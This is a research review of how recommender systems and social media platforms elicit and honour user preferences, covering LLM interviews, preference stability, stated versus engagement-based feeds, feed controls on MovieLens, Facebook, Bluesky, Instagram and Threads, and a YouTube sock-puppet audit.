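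Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, tested a chatbot system that works this way. It learns from complete profiles which preferences go together, then asks each new user five questions. On medical, mathematical, commonsense and social problems, its answers scored 80.8% for fit with users' preferences, against 68.5% for a far larger model that had learned to ask questions by trial and error. Most of the benefit came from the known links between preferences, and choosing the questions adaptively saved only about one question per conversation. Because the system relies on typical patterns, it serves untypical people less well, such as a clinician who wants plain language, unless it happens to ask about the preference that sets them apart.

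This test involved no humans, only simulated users that answered from fixed profiles and volunteered nothing. When Bose and colleagues made them more talkative, the trial-and-error model began to refer to earlier statements that the user had never made, and the simulated user went along with them. *BED-LLM* (2025) tested a similar way of choosing questions about film tastes on 200 simulated users. The method led to better recommendations than simply telling an LLM to ask good questions, and its advantage was clearest when the questioner and the simulated user were models from different families. Guessing a user's tastes may be easier when the same kind of model fills both roles, which is a reason to be wary of elicitation results from studies without human participants.

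A system that asks people questions also needs a rule for when to stop. *VISTA* (2026) describes a survey that ranks its questions by how much each should improve predictions of the person's later answers. The survey ends when the expected improvement from the best remaining question falls below a set fraction of what it was at the start, so some people answer more questions than others.

### Interviews by a language model

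*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test of LLM interviews with real people. GPT-4, then a leading model, questioned participants for five minutes on one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Other participants instead wrote a short paragraph about their preferences or, for articles only, labeled examples. GPT-4 then predicted how each person would judge new cases. The study had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each combination of subject and method.

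The interviews led to better predictions than the paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when speed also counted. Interviews made up of yes-or-no questions did better on all three subjects, although the sample was too small to be sure about the stolen bread. People found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less. The paragraphs about email addresses led to slightly worse predictions than no information, perhaps by chance, but some people misdescribed their standards. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one that ended in ".edu".

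*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to Bluesky feeds with 400 participants. Everyone first described a feed they would like. An LLM then interviewed half of them about what the feed was for, which topics belonged in it, and what tone or other qualities the posts should have. The other half got written advice to think about the same things and wrote a second description. Each person then rated the top 20 posts from both of their feeds, drawn from a fixed collection of 20,000 posts, and said which feed they preferred.

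Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed from the interview, 29% preferred their first feed and 23% had no preference. They liked 56% of the posts in the interview feed and disliked 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in the first feed. Practice alone could have improved the second description, since it always came after the first. But the people given written advice had the same practice, and their second feed was not significantly better than their first.

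The interviewer mostly helped by asking about things that people had left vague. One participant wanted news about "my community", and the interviewer needed only one question to learn that this meant northeast Ohio. The interview took longer than writing from advice, but people rated the mental effort about the same and their frustration slightly lower, at 3.4 versus 4.0 on a 20-point scale.

Some interviews made people's requests too specific. Several participants found the new feed repetitive, and one who had asked for Star Wars posts got fewer of them because the added conditions reduced the weight of the main request. The interviewer had no information about which posts were available, so it could lead people to describe kinds of posts that were scarce.

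The interview also seems to have changed people's standards. Interviewed participants rated their first feed lower than the other group rated theirs. Popowski and colleagues suspect that the interview made people think harder about what they wanted. That may bring their answers closer to their reflective preferences, but it also means that the interviewer helped form the preferences it was recording. Li and colleagues looked for a similar influence and found none. People who had talked to GPT-4 judged the test cases much like those who had only written a paragraph.

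### The same question on another day

Every method here assumes that a preference lasts long enough to be worth measuring. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking participants to choose between two fictional kidney patients. Participants saw 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs recurred across sessions. In the larger of two experiments (52 people analyzed), participants chose their usual patient at least 99% of the time on three easy pairs and 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial pairs. Someone who departs from their usual choice 14% of the time would give two different answers about 24% of the time if asked the same question twice (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

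Carelessness probably doesn't explain why people changed their answers to repeated pairs. A confirmation window let them take back each choice, and they did so less than 2% of the time for these pairs. They also spent longer on answers that differed from their usual choice. On one controversial pair, those answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. Answers varied most when the person's estimated weights gave the two patients similar scores. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this, so changing answers are compatible with unchanging weights. For example, someone with a constant 60% chance of choosing one patient would give different answers 48% of the time when shown the same pair twice.

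The weights may shift as well. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Models of two sessions with the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs. The figure was 88% when the researchers generated the answers from one fixed rule, so the limits of the method explain only part of people's inconsistency. Models of two different people agreed on about 74%, which suggests that people's choices on different days are only a little more alike than the choices of two strangers. The real gap is probably larger, because the models of different people drew on all of their sessions and were therefore less noisy.

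A larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found instability in the same range. It analyzed 404 people who had completed three to five sessions. On average, they departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers then trained models to predict each person's choices. For people whose answers and estimated weights both shifted a lot, one model's error rate was 16 percentage points higher than for the steadiest group, and predictions tended to get worse as more time passed since training.

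Some people relied more and more on the one feature they cared about most, while others kept weighing many features and changed their relative importance from session to session. Keswani and colleagues point out that the people who simplified may have done so because they had worked out what they think, or because they were tired. A designer should follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second, but the choices look the same in both, so the researchers recommend asking people for their reasons as well.

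These findings also show a problem with active learning. Close calls are the most informative about where a person draws the line, but people answer them least consistently. One remedy is to repeat the hard questions on several days, but this uses up much of the time that active learning saves.

The participants were laypeople deciding about imaginary patients, so doctors or real patients might answer more consistently. The percentages also don't carry over directly to feeds, where changing one's mind about films or football is harmless and sometimes desirable, and where the operator can ask users again a week later. Inconsistent answers are a more serious problem for a hospital that bases an allocation rule on a single survey.

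### Order, wording and starting values

Some of this instability could come from how the pairs were presented. Both kidney studies shuffled the order of the features and switched the patients between left and right to keep people from recognizing repeated pairs. If the order swayed someone's answer, the averages would include that effect.

The form of a control can also affect what people say they want. Dokoupil, Peska and Boratto (*Looks Can Be Deceiving*, 2023) gave 106 people eight rounds of film recommendations. In each round, one list was based only on predicted relevance. The other also aimed for novelty and diversity, and participants could set the balance with sliders after each round. They chose films that were less novel and less diverse than the lists built from their own settings. In the better liked of two versions, the films shown averaged 0.66 for diversity on a scale from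 0 to 1, and the films people picked averaged 0.52.

The wording may explain part of this gap. Participants picked films they would consider watching "tonight", while the sliders concerned recommendations in general. A person can want a varied list and still want a familiar kind of film this evening.

*Comparing User Interfaces for Customizing Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* reports a second experiment, in which Dokoupil, Boratto and Peska tested whether a different control would help. Each of the 121 participants used one of four controls. Two were identical-looking sliders, on which raising one quality lowered the others. The third had buttons from "less" to "more", where "more" doubled the current weight. The fourth gave people virtual coins to distribute, with only a few new ones each round. Someone who wanted somewhat more novelty could therefore end up with quite different weights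 depending on the control. People perceived the controls differently but used them in broadly similar ways, although groups of about 30 were too small to reveal modest differences.

People in the first experiment had asked for more novelty and diversity than they went on to choose, so one of the two sliders raised the weight on relevance after the person had set it, without showing the change. This is in effect a hidden control weight, although it may give people films they like better.

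The system also estimated starting values for the sliders from the films each person had picked at the outset. If someone left the sliders alone, their "stated" preference was therefore one the system had inferred from their behavior. The experiment didn't vary the starting values, so it can't show how strongly they influenced people.

### Do stated preferences guide a feed better than behavior?

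Platforms could avoid these problems by relying on clicks, so stated preferences need to add something that behavior doesn't. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they collected, for each of 806 users in the United States, the first ten tweets from the person's engagement-ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts the person followed. The newest tweets served as a baseline because they reflect whom people chose to follow, without ranking by the platform. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, in mixed order, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

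Differences here are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much tweets in the baseline normally vary. Tweets in the engagement feed expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents (by 0.24) than tweets in the baseline. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers also felt worse about their political opponents after reading tweets from the engagement feed. Engagement was a passable guide to what readers said they wanted overall, since they wanted the engagement feed's tweets very slightly more than the baseline's (by 0.06), but not on politics, where they wanted its tweets less (by 0.18).

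Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. Each of the roughly 20 tweets a person rated got 1 point if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't. The top ten made up the feed, with ties broken at random. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed. A feed like this could strengthen an echo chamber, in which people mostly encounter views they already hold.

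Ties are unavoidable with only three possible scores for 20 tweets, and the method of breaking them affected the results. When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility to the other side, the feed became much less hostile and no longer increased exposure to the reader's own side. Stated preferences were consistent with either result, so a designer had to choose between them.

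The simulation could make the feed look either worse or better than it would be in practice. Engagement ranking had supplied about half of the 20 tweets, so there may have been few civil posts from opponents to choose from. The feed was also built from what people had just said they wanted, and nobody used it afterwards, so the experiment can't show that people would have been happier with it.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), a more recent comparison, found no narrowing of views. The participants were 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. In a survey, they first had a minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among posts of the same kinds, according to how much of each they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but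 had not engaged with them more. Later, each participant built a feed for a fictional young person from 15 posts. These feeds put more trustworthy sources at the top than a ranking by total engagement did, with a similar mix of political views.

This is weaker evidence against echo chambers than it looks. The researchers had chosen the 15 posts to include a balance of views, and they had excluded people whose stated and revealed preferences did not differ. Participants were also deciding what somebody else should see. Many people might recommend balanced news to a stranger but not want their opponents' posts in their own feed.

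Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' value sliders avoid that problem because people set them for their own X feeds. The resulting feeds contained more posts about the welfare of others, while X's engagement ranking favored values centered on the individual. This fits the finding that Twitter users want less hostility than engagement ranking shows them, although here too people may have been describing who they would like to be.

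The film experiment gives a reason not to rely too much on what people say they want. Participants gave the relevance-only list an average of 3.2 stars out of 5, but gave the two versions that used their slider settings 2.3 and 2.7. Their ratings, which are also stated preferences, conflicted with their slider settings. Asking about particular items may be more reliable than asking how much novelty someone wants, because people can judge a film more easily than an abstract quality. One result suggests that the wish for variety was real, however. People who had picked more films than average from the mixed lists in the first two rounds gave the later recommendations 2.97 stars, compared with 2.61 from the rest. But they may just have been easier to please, since the experiment didn't assign anyone to pick adventurous films.

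## Do people use the controls, and what do they change?

Many of the experiments above showed people a control and paid them to try it. On an ordinary platform, a person has to find the control, decide to use it, choose what to change, and return when the setting no longer suits them. Even when many people complete one of these steps, very few may complete the next. Nearly all the evidence on these steps comes from social feeds and film recommendations.

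### A choice of algorithms on MovieLens

Two field studies from 2015 tested controls on MovieLens, a film recommendation site. In the first, *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms*, Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues let people switch between four algorithms named after role-playing game characters. The "Peasant" made non-personalized recommendations. The "Warrior" and the "Wizard" applied different mathematical methods to a person's ratings, and the "Bard" used points the person had given to groups of films. The site started each returning user on the Peasant, the Warrior or the Wizard at random, and showed a short notice pointing to the control.

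Over about five months, 748 of 3,005 users (25%) switched algorithms at least once, and 539 of them settled on a different one from the one they started with. Most tried two or three and then stopped using the control, and the median was three switches. One user made 7,296 switches, 64% of all those on the site.

A quarter is high compared with the figures for large platforms below, but MovieLens had several advantages. Everyone saw the notice, the control was in the bar at the top of the page, and switching took effect immediately. The users were also enthusiasts. Half had had accounts for more than four and a half years, and the median user had rated 354 films.

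Even so, three quarters of them never switched from the algorithm they had been randomly assigned. Those who did experiment ended up with each algorithm at similar rates wherever they had started, so the starting algorithm mattered mainly by affecting whether people experimented at all. People who started on the Peasant were the most likely to try another algorithm, which suggests that dissatisfaction gets some people to look for a control.

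The second study gave MovieLens users two buttons, "more popular" and "less popular", that immediately changed their list of films. According to Harper, one of the researchers, most people moved toward more popular films, a minority moved toward obscure ones, and some wanted to keep the list much as it was. The site's default was apparently too obscure for most users, but no single setting would have suited them all. People also rated their adjusted list as more helpful than the original, although they may have been favoring a list they had just made.

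### Finding a setting

Few platforms show people a notice about their settings when they arrive. In *Awareness, Navigation, and Use of Feed Control Settings Online*, Hsu, Vaccaro and colleagues (2020) counted 120 settings on Facebook and tested what people knew about them. They showed 75 people a list of 35 settings, 24 real and 11 invented, and asked which existed. On average, people got 23 right, one fewer than if they had answered "exists" every time. About half did no better than chance on a measure that corrects for this kind of guessing. Most thought Facebook had no settings for personalized ads. People who spent more time on Facebook were more confident in their answers but no more accurate.

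The researchers then asked 36 other people to find six settings on their own accounts, and everyone had trouble with at least one. Ten people who were looking for a way to permanently delete their account chose the option that only deactivates it. Facebook redesigned one of the pages during the study and moved the setting for message sounds under the heading "Browser". People took an average of 34 seconds to turn the sounds off before the change and 73 seconds after it.

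Hsu and colleagues also showed people each setting and asked whether they wanted to change it. Of 35 people, 33 changed something, which means many had left settings alone even though they weren't content with them. But a researcher asking about every setting prompts people much more strongly than any menu does, and some people changed settings they had misunderstood. Eight believed that turning off ad personalization, or removing interests or advertisers from their profile, would mean fewer ads.

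People may also be less likely to change anything on a longer page. All 13 people who saw the old notification page changed something on it, compared with about a fifth of those who saw the new page, which had more settings. People most often left a setting alone because they had no preference.

These interviews took place in 2019, and Facebook's menus have changed since. An older survey, Pew Research Center's *Many Facebook users don't understand how the site's news feed works*, points to another obstacle, which is that people have no reason to look for controls they don't believe exist. Notable shares of users thought ordinary people had little control over the feed, and notable shares had never tried to influence it.

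### How many people use controls on large platforms

Platforms seldom publish figures on how many people use their controls. The best general account is *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which summarizes a workshop with experts from seven large platforms. The experts said that, apart from following accounts, at most a few percent of users used any given control. No published counts support this estimate, but it is consistent with Meta's admission about Shape Your Feed that few people volunteer instructions.

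Low reported use of controls seems to conflict with one result from the Facebook interviews, in which 86% of people had unfollowed someone. Several had forgotten doing it, and one was surprised to find their mother on the list. But an unfollow list builds up over years, while a platform probably counts use over a much shorter period. People can also unfollow someone from the post that annoyed them, without opening a settings page.

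Controls over time spent on a platform fare no better. Meta expected 99% of teenagers not to use an optional feature that reminds them to take a break, and *Measuring Risk* (2026), a report by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, describes that forecast as accurate. A company that can predict this knows that making the feature optional will leave almost everyone's experience unchanged.

### Building a feed or borrowing one on Bluesky

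Bluesky comes closest to a public record of how many people choose their own algorithm, because anyone can read much of its data. In *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) collected that data in January 2026 and found that 41,955 people had created a custom feed, about 0.13% of the 31.8 million active accounts.

More people use feeds that somebody else has built, but the number is uncertain because Bluesky doesn't show who has pinned or read a feed. It does show likes, and the feeds had about 1.32 million. If each like came from a different person, 4% of accounts would have liked a feed, but the real share is lower because many people like more than one. Quelle and Bovet's *Bluesky* (2024) counted 295,902 likes from 139,033 people, or about two each. At that rate, the likes in 2026 would come from about 620,000 people, or 2% of accounts.

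The share of regular users who read custom feeds is probably higher than this. People can read a feed without liking it, and the count of active accounts must include many that their owners rarely open, because it covers 96% of all the accounts the researchers found.

Building a feed takes much more work than liking one. When Zhou and colleagues collected their data, Bluesky's own app had no tool for building feeds, so people relied on outside services. Most feeds select posts by matching keywords, which often means writing a regular expression, a compact code that describes patterns in text. Some of the 24 creators the researchers interviewed said they didn't fully understand the expression they had written and avoided changing it.

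Borrowing spreads the benefit of this work, but very unevenly. Among feeds with at least one like, the median was three likes, and only 121 feeds had more than 1,000. One of the most-liked feeds in 2024, "For You", was described as one that "learns what you like", so some people evidently choose an algorithm that needs no further instructions from them.

### Non-personalized feeds in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. The European Commission lists TikTok, Facebook and Instagram among the platforms that let people turn off personalization. None of these companies appears to have published how many Europeans turn it off.

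Even if a figure for use of the alternative feed existed, it would partly measure how much inconvenience people tolerate. The civil society groups Bits of Freedom, Convocation Research + Design, EDRi and GFF (2025) filed a complaint in April 2025 that Meta made the feed hard to choose and impossible to set as the default. That November, EU DisinfoLab (2025), a nonprofit that studies disinformation, reported that Instagram users on Android had to go through several menus to reach the feed, lost access to their direct messages while they used it, and had to select it again each time they opened the app.

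Meta has a commercial reason not to make the switch easier. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which researchers moved users to a roughly chronological feed. Over three months, the time those users spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. This doesn't establish that people liked the chronological feed less, since it may just have been easier to stop using.

### Bringing the control to the person

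If people rarely visit a settings page, a designer can ask about their preferences in the feed instead. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested this with a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos. The user enters a preference as a short title, such as "cooking", and marks it "See More" or "Avoid". While the user watches, the extension suggests new preferences, asks whether a borderline video fits an existing one, and occasionally summarizes what the feed has contained.

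Compass also adjusts the feed automatically. If fewer than 6% of the videos over the past 48 hours match a "See More" wish, it searches for suitable videos, then plays and likes them in a background tab, so that YouTube's algorithm registers an interest. If that works too slowly, it inserts matching videos into the feed. It removes videos that match an "Avoid" wish.

Eight people used the full extension. Seven others used a version without the prompts. This version steered YouTube once when they created a wish, and afterwards only if they pressed a button on a separate page. Everyone could do up to five half-hour sessions over 10 days.

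| Average per person | With prompts | Without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes created | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| Later refinements of a wish | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Rounds of background steering | 21.5 | 5.9 |
| Videos matching a "See More" wish | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Watch time on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Videos matching an "Avoid" wish | 6.5% | 19.0% |

Both groups created about ten wishes each, so the group without prompts was just as interested in shaping the feed at the start. But the seven people in that group later made only one refinement between them, pausing or resuming a wish, and one of them forgot the extension existed.

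The refinements in the other group were mostly small. Of the 92, 76 marked a video as a good or bad example of a wish, and ten changed the wording. The prompts got people to react to a video already on the screen, which takes far less effort than rewriting a preference.

The background steering and the 107 inserted videos probably improved the feed more than these refinements did. Feeds in the full version matched people's wishes well from the first session and stayed level, while feeds in the other group improved by about six percentage points per session but never caught up. If refinement had been responsible, the gap should have grown as refinements accumulated. The experiment changed the prompts and the automatic upkeep together, so it can't separate their effects. Also, an automatic classifier decided which videos matched, without asking the participants.

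The difference for unwanted videos was not statistically significant. Both versions filtered out such videos, so a large difference was unlikely, and a study of 15 people could easily miss a moderate one.

People with the full version also felt more in control. Some of that feeling could come simply from Compass announcing what it is doing. However, *Placebo Effect of Control Settings* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment with 762 people that the placebo effect of feed controls was much smaller than earlier research had reported.

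Even with groups of only eight and seven people, a gap of 92 refinements to one is unlikely to be due to chance. But groups this small are much less useful for predicting how the public would react. If one person in ten found the prompts unbearable, a random group of eight would include no such person 43% of the time (0.9⁸). The participants also weren't a random sample of the public. The researchers recruited them through personal contacts, 14 of the 15 were aged 18 to 24, and each received $80. Nobody knows how many would have kept the extension after the tenth day.

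### Mostly topics, sometimes variety

The two groups wrote 154 wishes between them, and most named a topic, a program or a creator. People asked for more soccer, cooking, travel and video games. Eleven of the 13 wishes about low-quality content, such as pranks, "ragebait" and AI-generated filler, were to avoid it. People seldom asked for a slower pace, more variety or help with compulsive viewing.

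Barua and colleagues suspect that prompts attached to a video draw attention to what is on the screen. The form may have had a similar effect in both groups, because it required a title and a direction, which suits a request like "less gambling" much better than "let me stop after twenty minutes".

A second project suggests that people do want things from a feed that its controls don't let them ask for. In *Pilot*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2026) built a feed editor for Bluesky and tested it in two laboratory studies, with seven people and then ten. In the second study, the researchers asked participants what they couldn't express with the controls. Six of the ten wanted more variety, more balance or a steady supply of unfamiliar posts. One wanted about 10% of the algorithm "not really listening to me". A log of the settings participants changed would not have recorded these wishes.

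In the first study, people built a feed on a subject of their choice using filters and weights. Filters include or exclude posts outright, and weights move posts up or down. People used filters for things they were certain about and weights for matters of degree. One participant liked filters because their effect was "binary", while another used weights almost entirely, for fear that filters would make them miss something. In Shape Your Feed, Meta chooses between filtering and weighting on the user's behalf.

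People usually planned the filters that included posts. One person filtered a science feed for "education", found the filter too narrow and added "student". But people nearly always excluded things in reaction to a post they had just seen, typically by clicking on the word or author they wanted to exclude. For example, one person excluded "AI" and "GPT" as soon as they saw a post about generative AI.

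Weights were harder to judge. Some people changed them by one point at a time and others by five or more, and two said they couldn't tell how large a change to make.

### What makes a control feel like work

For the second study, Goyal and colleagues divided the editor into three versions:

- The simplest had four buttons on each post, from wanting more of it to rarely seeing it.
- The middle version added filters, requests in ordinary language and a visible list of the person's stored preferences.
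- The fullest version also had weights, topics that people could click on inside a post, explanations of the ranking and a history of changes.

Four of the ten participants found a simpler version more demanding than a fuller one, although the researchers had expected effort to rise with the number of controls. These participants found it tiring not to know whether an action would do what they meant. With the simplest version, a person could tell the system that they disliked a post but not why. One participant rejected posts in a language they couldn't read, and the system recorded this as a dislike of art and design. The clickable topics solved much of this problem. When a post concerned both Elon Musk and podcasts, a participant could ask for less of one and more of the other.

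People used the text box less than the systems built around free text might suggest. With the fullest version, only four people typed a request, while nine still used the buttons on posts. People had mostly got what they wanted by other means. Three people turned to the text box first because it saved them from thinking of keywords.

People also disagreed about which kind of effort was worse. One complained that weights left "the burden on my calibration". Another missed the weights when they were gone, because pressing a plus sign was easier than thinking of the right word. A platform that offers only one method, however simple, will require some users to make the kind of effort they like least.

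More people said the controls got in the way of reading as controls were added: one for the simplest version, three for the middle one and five for the fullest. How much effort people would put in also depended on the content. One person would put a lot of work into a feed of research papers but very little into one about food or travel. Another said that if social media began to feel like work, they would close the tab and open Reddit.

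Everyone started with the simplest version, so practice may have made the later ones seem easier. Ten participants are also too few to estimate how common any of these reactions is. Even if they were a random sample, a reaction shared by six of them would be compatible with a true share of about 26% to 88%. Interviews like these are better for finding ways a control can fail, since one person whose feed goes wrong is enough to show that it can happen.

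### Stored rules need upkeep

One of the ten participants excluded a dietary term and got an empty feed, because the filter also removed useful posts that only mentioned the word. Switching the rule from matching the word to matching the topic brought the posts back. The participant said they would have given up if this had happened on an ordinary platform.

Goyal and colleagues use the term "preference debt" for the work that builds up when stored rules together no longer reflect what a person wants. A quick reaction takes almost no effort, but it may create a rule that is too broad, matches nothing or conflicts with another. One participant predicted that they would spoil their own feed with the buttons and have to repair it every couple of days. Another cleaned up the preferences the system had already recorded before adding any new ones.

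After a 75-minute session, seven people expected to use the buttons constantly while reading but to open the list of stored preferences only every week or two. The experience with Compass suggests that this was optimistic. Compass users also meant to shape their feeds, but they hardly ever went back without reminders.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that systems flag rules that contradict each other, let temporary ones expire, and ask users from time to time whether old ones still apply. They did not test these ideas. A person who blocks a subject for a serious reason would not want that rule to expire without warning.

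In the MovieLens logs, the longest record of use covered here, most people made a few changes and then stopped. That may be all anyone needs when choosing among four algorithms. A list of topics goes out of date sooner, because people's interests change and so do the words they use for them.

### The people who use controls are not typical

Of the MovieLens users who switched algorithms, 83% signed in again at least a week later, compared with 55% of those who didn't. Ekstrand and colleagues think this is probably because active users are more interested in such features, though the control may have given people a reason to return. The same self-selection affects the small studies. All but three of the participants in the two Pilot studies worked or studied in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and few people responded when the researchers advertised on Bluesky itself.

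Controls can affect people who never use them, because a platform can use the reactions of a few people to rank posts for everyone. Cunningham and colleagues report that the use of controls, though rare, agrees well with survey answers and independent measures of quality. A few thousand taps on "not interested" can therefore help identify posts that many others would dislike. They can also make the tastes of the most active users the default for everyone else.

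Short surveys about single posts avoid part of that problem, because the platform chooses at random whom to ask. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used them, and several had trained models to predict how other people would have answered. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions accounted for roughly 4% of the variation. Such predictions can give people who never touch a control some influence, but they are only rough guesses about what those people would have said.

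## Do the controls that platforms offer work?

A control that few people use can still work well for them, as long as using it changes their feed. Large platforms have announced several new feed controls since December 2025, but the best independent tests are of YouTube's buttons as they worked in 2022.

### Topics on Instagram, Facebook and Threads

Instagram launched Your Algorithm on 10 December 2025, at first only for its short videos (Reels) and only in the United States. It shows people an AI-written summary of the topics that shape their recommendations and lets them type in topics they want to see more or less of. Instagram extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed in June, according to the company's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025, since updated). A change in one place now applies in all three. Some recommended posts carry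 a label such as "From Running", which links back to the settings. Labels like this could help people see the effect of their choices, which they often couldn't do with the value sliders.

Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that Facebook also added a chatbot prompt in October 2026, which lets people describe what they want in their own words. After someone taps "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked about the post. In principle, this could prevent the misunderstandings that arose with Pilot's simplest buttons.

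Threads, Meta's text-based network, lets people request temporary changes to their feeds. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) describes the first version, released in February. A person writes a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what they want more or less of, and Threads adjusts their feed for three days. Anyone who reposts the request gets the same adjustment. Public posts don't suit sensitive requests, such as one for fewer posts about dieting. In June, Threads added Your Algo, which keeps requests private. People can choose whether a request lasts one, three or seven days, according to Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution*.

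Expiry prevents old rules from piling up, and three days is plenty for avoiding spoilers about a TV show. But it works poorly for lasting preferences. Someone who always wants less stressful news has to repeat the request at least 52 times a year. Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, said in Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* that engaging with a lot of the requested posts should lead the main algorithm to keep showing them. A request for more of something can therefore become permanent if the person engages with the posts, but a request for less can't become permanent this way, because people can't react to posts they no longer see.

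### What the topic controls leave alone

These controls raise or lower posts on a topic, but none lets a person change how much a reply or a minute of viewing counts toward a post's ranking. According to Thurrott's *Facebook Gives Users More Control Over Their Newsfeed*, Facebook said in 2022 that "Show more", since renamed "Interested", would temporarily increase the ranking score of a post and others like it. *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) likewise reports that a newly added interest gets extra weight for a limited period. If every cooking post gets the same boost, predicted engagement still determines which cooking post comes first.

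Meta's *User Control*, updated in March 2026, lists many other settings, including hidden words, limits on sensitive and political content, a 30-day "snooze" for suggested posts, and a feed of followed accounts with the newest posts first. The chronological feed does change the objective, from predicted engagement to recency, but it is only one preset alternative.

Meta has changed the objective of Facebook Reels itself. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model, trained on survey answers, that predicts how well a video matches a person's interests. The final ranking formula uses this score to modestly boost promising videos and demote poor matches. Users' stated preferences therefore do influence the ranking, but Meta decides how much weight they get.

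The other large platforms differ mainly in how far their controls go beyond topics. Lindsey Gamble's *Threads Tests ‘Dear Algo’ Feature* lists TikTok's Manage Topics and YouTube's Customize Your Feed as part of the same trend. X has a "not interested" button and a separate feed of followed accounts. It publishes its algorithm's weights but has no setting for changing them. Bluesky lets people replace the whole algorithm, so they can choose a different objective if somebody has built a feed for it.

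### More posts from the accounts people follow

Instagram's users have asked to see more posts from accounts they follow, which is a simpler request than a new objective. The Your Algorithm tool did not let them ask for this when it reached the main feed in June 2026, as Bell (2026) noted in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*. Later that month, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, presented four ideas for making the tool easier to find and use, including a panel that opens when people drag down the home screen. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*, noted that these experiments still left out some of users' biggest requests.

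People can get a feed that contains only followed accounts, or snooze suggestions for a month, but they can't set the mix of posts in the default feed. Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022) said the company was exploring ways to personalize how much people see from friends, groups and pages.

Platforms could give users more control with little technical difficulty. For instance, X could let users change the multiplier of 0.75 that it applies to posts from accounts they don't follow. Suppose the holiday photo that scored 0.13 in the example of X's ranking comes from an account the viewer follows, and the political post that scored 0.24 comes from one they don't. The multiplier reduces the political post's score to 0.18, so it still ranks first. If the viewer could lower the multiplier to 0.5, the political post would score 0.12 and the photo would rank first.

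The commercial obstacle is larger. Social Media Today observed that AI-recommended Reels were driving Instagram's gains in engagement, so letting people control what they see could reduce use. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* appears to reproduce a text from Mosseri's Threads account. The text says that the major apps' main feeds consist mostly of accounts people never decided to follow, which is part of the users' complaint, and that the apps would be "significantly less important" without this model.

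### Pressing "Not interested" forty times

Outsiders can test whether a button works as labeled instead of relying on the platform's announcements. In an algorithm audit, they repeatedly give a system chosen inputs and record the outputs. In a sock-puppet audit, the inputs come from scripts that pose as users by logging in, watching videos and pressing buttons. Researchers can make these puppets behave alike in every respect but one, then attribute any consistent difference in the recommendations they receive to that difference in behavior.

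Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, ran 140 puppets in August 2022, of which 139 worked. The puppets covered four topics: the alt-right, militant atheism, and the American political left and right. Each puppet first watched 40 videos on its topic, for up to half an hour per video. This raised the topic's share of the top ten homepage recommendations from 2–11% to 20–37%, depending on the topic.

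The puppet then made 40 attempts to get rid of the topic, always by the same method, such as finding the first matching video on its homepage, pressing "Not interested" and refreshing the page. A comparison group only refreshed the page. The researchers also surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube and weighted the answers by age and gender to represent all such adults.

| Method | Change in unwanted videos on the homepage | Knew the button existed | Effectiveness according to users (1–5) |
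|---|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | −88% | 56% | 3.4 |
| Deleting videos from the history | −77% | 51% | 3.8 |
| "Don't recommend channel" | −49% | 35% | 4.1 |
| "Dislike" on watched videos | −45% | 94% | 2.5 |
| Watching neutral news | −38% | – | – |
| Only refreshing | +32% | – | – |

Only "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" produced a statistically significant drop in recommendations for all four topics. "Don't recommend channel" removed almost all recommendations from blocked channels, but other channels supplied videos on the same topic. The button that most people knew was one of the less effective ones, and 44% had not known about the most effective one.

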